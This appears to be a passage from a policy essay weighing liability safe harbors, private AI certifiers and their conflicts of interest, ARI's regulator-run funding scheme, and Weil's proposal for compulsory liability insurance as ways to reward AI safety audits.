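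In these texts, a good audit may earn a company protection in court rather than a lower compute requirement. The objections to such protection also apply to a lower compute requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity removes a company's reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Weil adds that a company facing lawsuits looks for any cost-effective way to reduce risk, while a company with a safe harbor does only what earns the certificate, like the developer in the compute example that trains for the test. In comments published by LawAI in 2025, Weil and a co-author argued that uncertainty about AI makes liability more useful.

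Weil also objects to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop among rating agencies for a favorable grade, and the agencies competed by being lenient. A pass worth 24,000 units a year would create the same temptation. SB 813 as enacted bans fees that depend on the result, but a certifier that wants to be hired again next year may still be lenient.

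Supporters of private certification, including Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, reply that governments understand AI less well than developers do and can't update rules fast enough. They say competing certifiers could keep their standards current, and the state could revoke the license of any that graded too easily. Weil answers that catching lenient certifiers would take much of the expertise that governments are said to lack.

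ARI tries to reduce the conflict of interest without ending private certification. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the certifiers. No certifier could depend on one developer for too much of its revenue. Once enough certifiers existed, two would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A large gap between their findings would prompt a review. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself to keep the expertise it needs to check the certifiers' work. This answers much of Weil's objection but requires a larger public agency.

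Other replies would narrow the protection. The forum post *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarizes Ball's proposal, in which certifiers would audit developers every year and the safe harbor would cover only harm from other people's misuse of a model. A comment on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, suggests that when harm exceeds a certain threshold, a certificate should only create a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured party could try to disprove. It also suggests making a company liable after the fact for harm serious enough that the company loses its certificate. Both changes would keep some reward for passing but still give the company a reason to worry about what the test missed.

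Weil would replace the safe harbor with compulsory liability insurance. The premium would fall as the insurer became convinced that the risk had fallen, so it would work like gradual credit without a legislature setting the amount per point. An insurer that certifies a dangerous developer as safe has to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to judge the risk accurately. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, in its early decades for this reason. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which Weil thinks works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. An AI-assisted cyberattack, however, may hurt people who never used the model.

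Weil concedes that no insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars, so a small chance of one would barely affect the premium. Weil points out that many precautions against smaller harms, such as containing agents and preventing model theft, also reduce the largest risks, and would keep public oversight for risks the premium doesn't cover. An effort floor could also help with those risks by funding research on them, while the premium rewards results on harms that an insurer can pay for.
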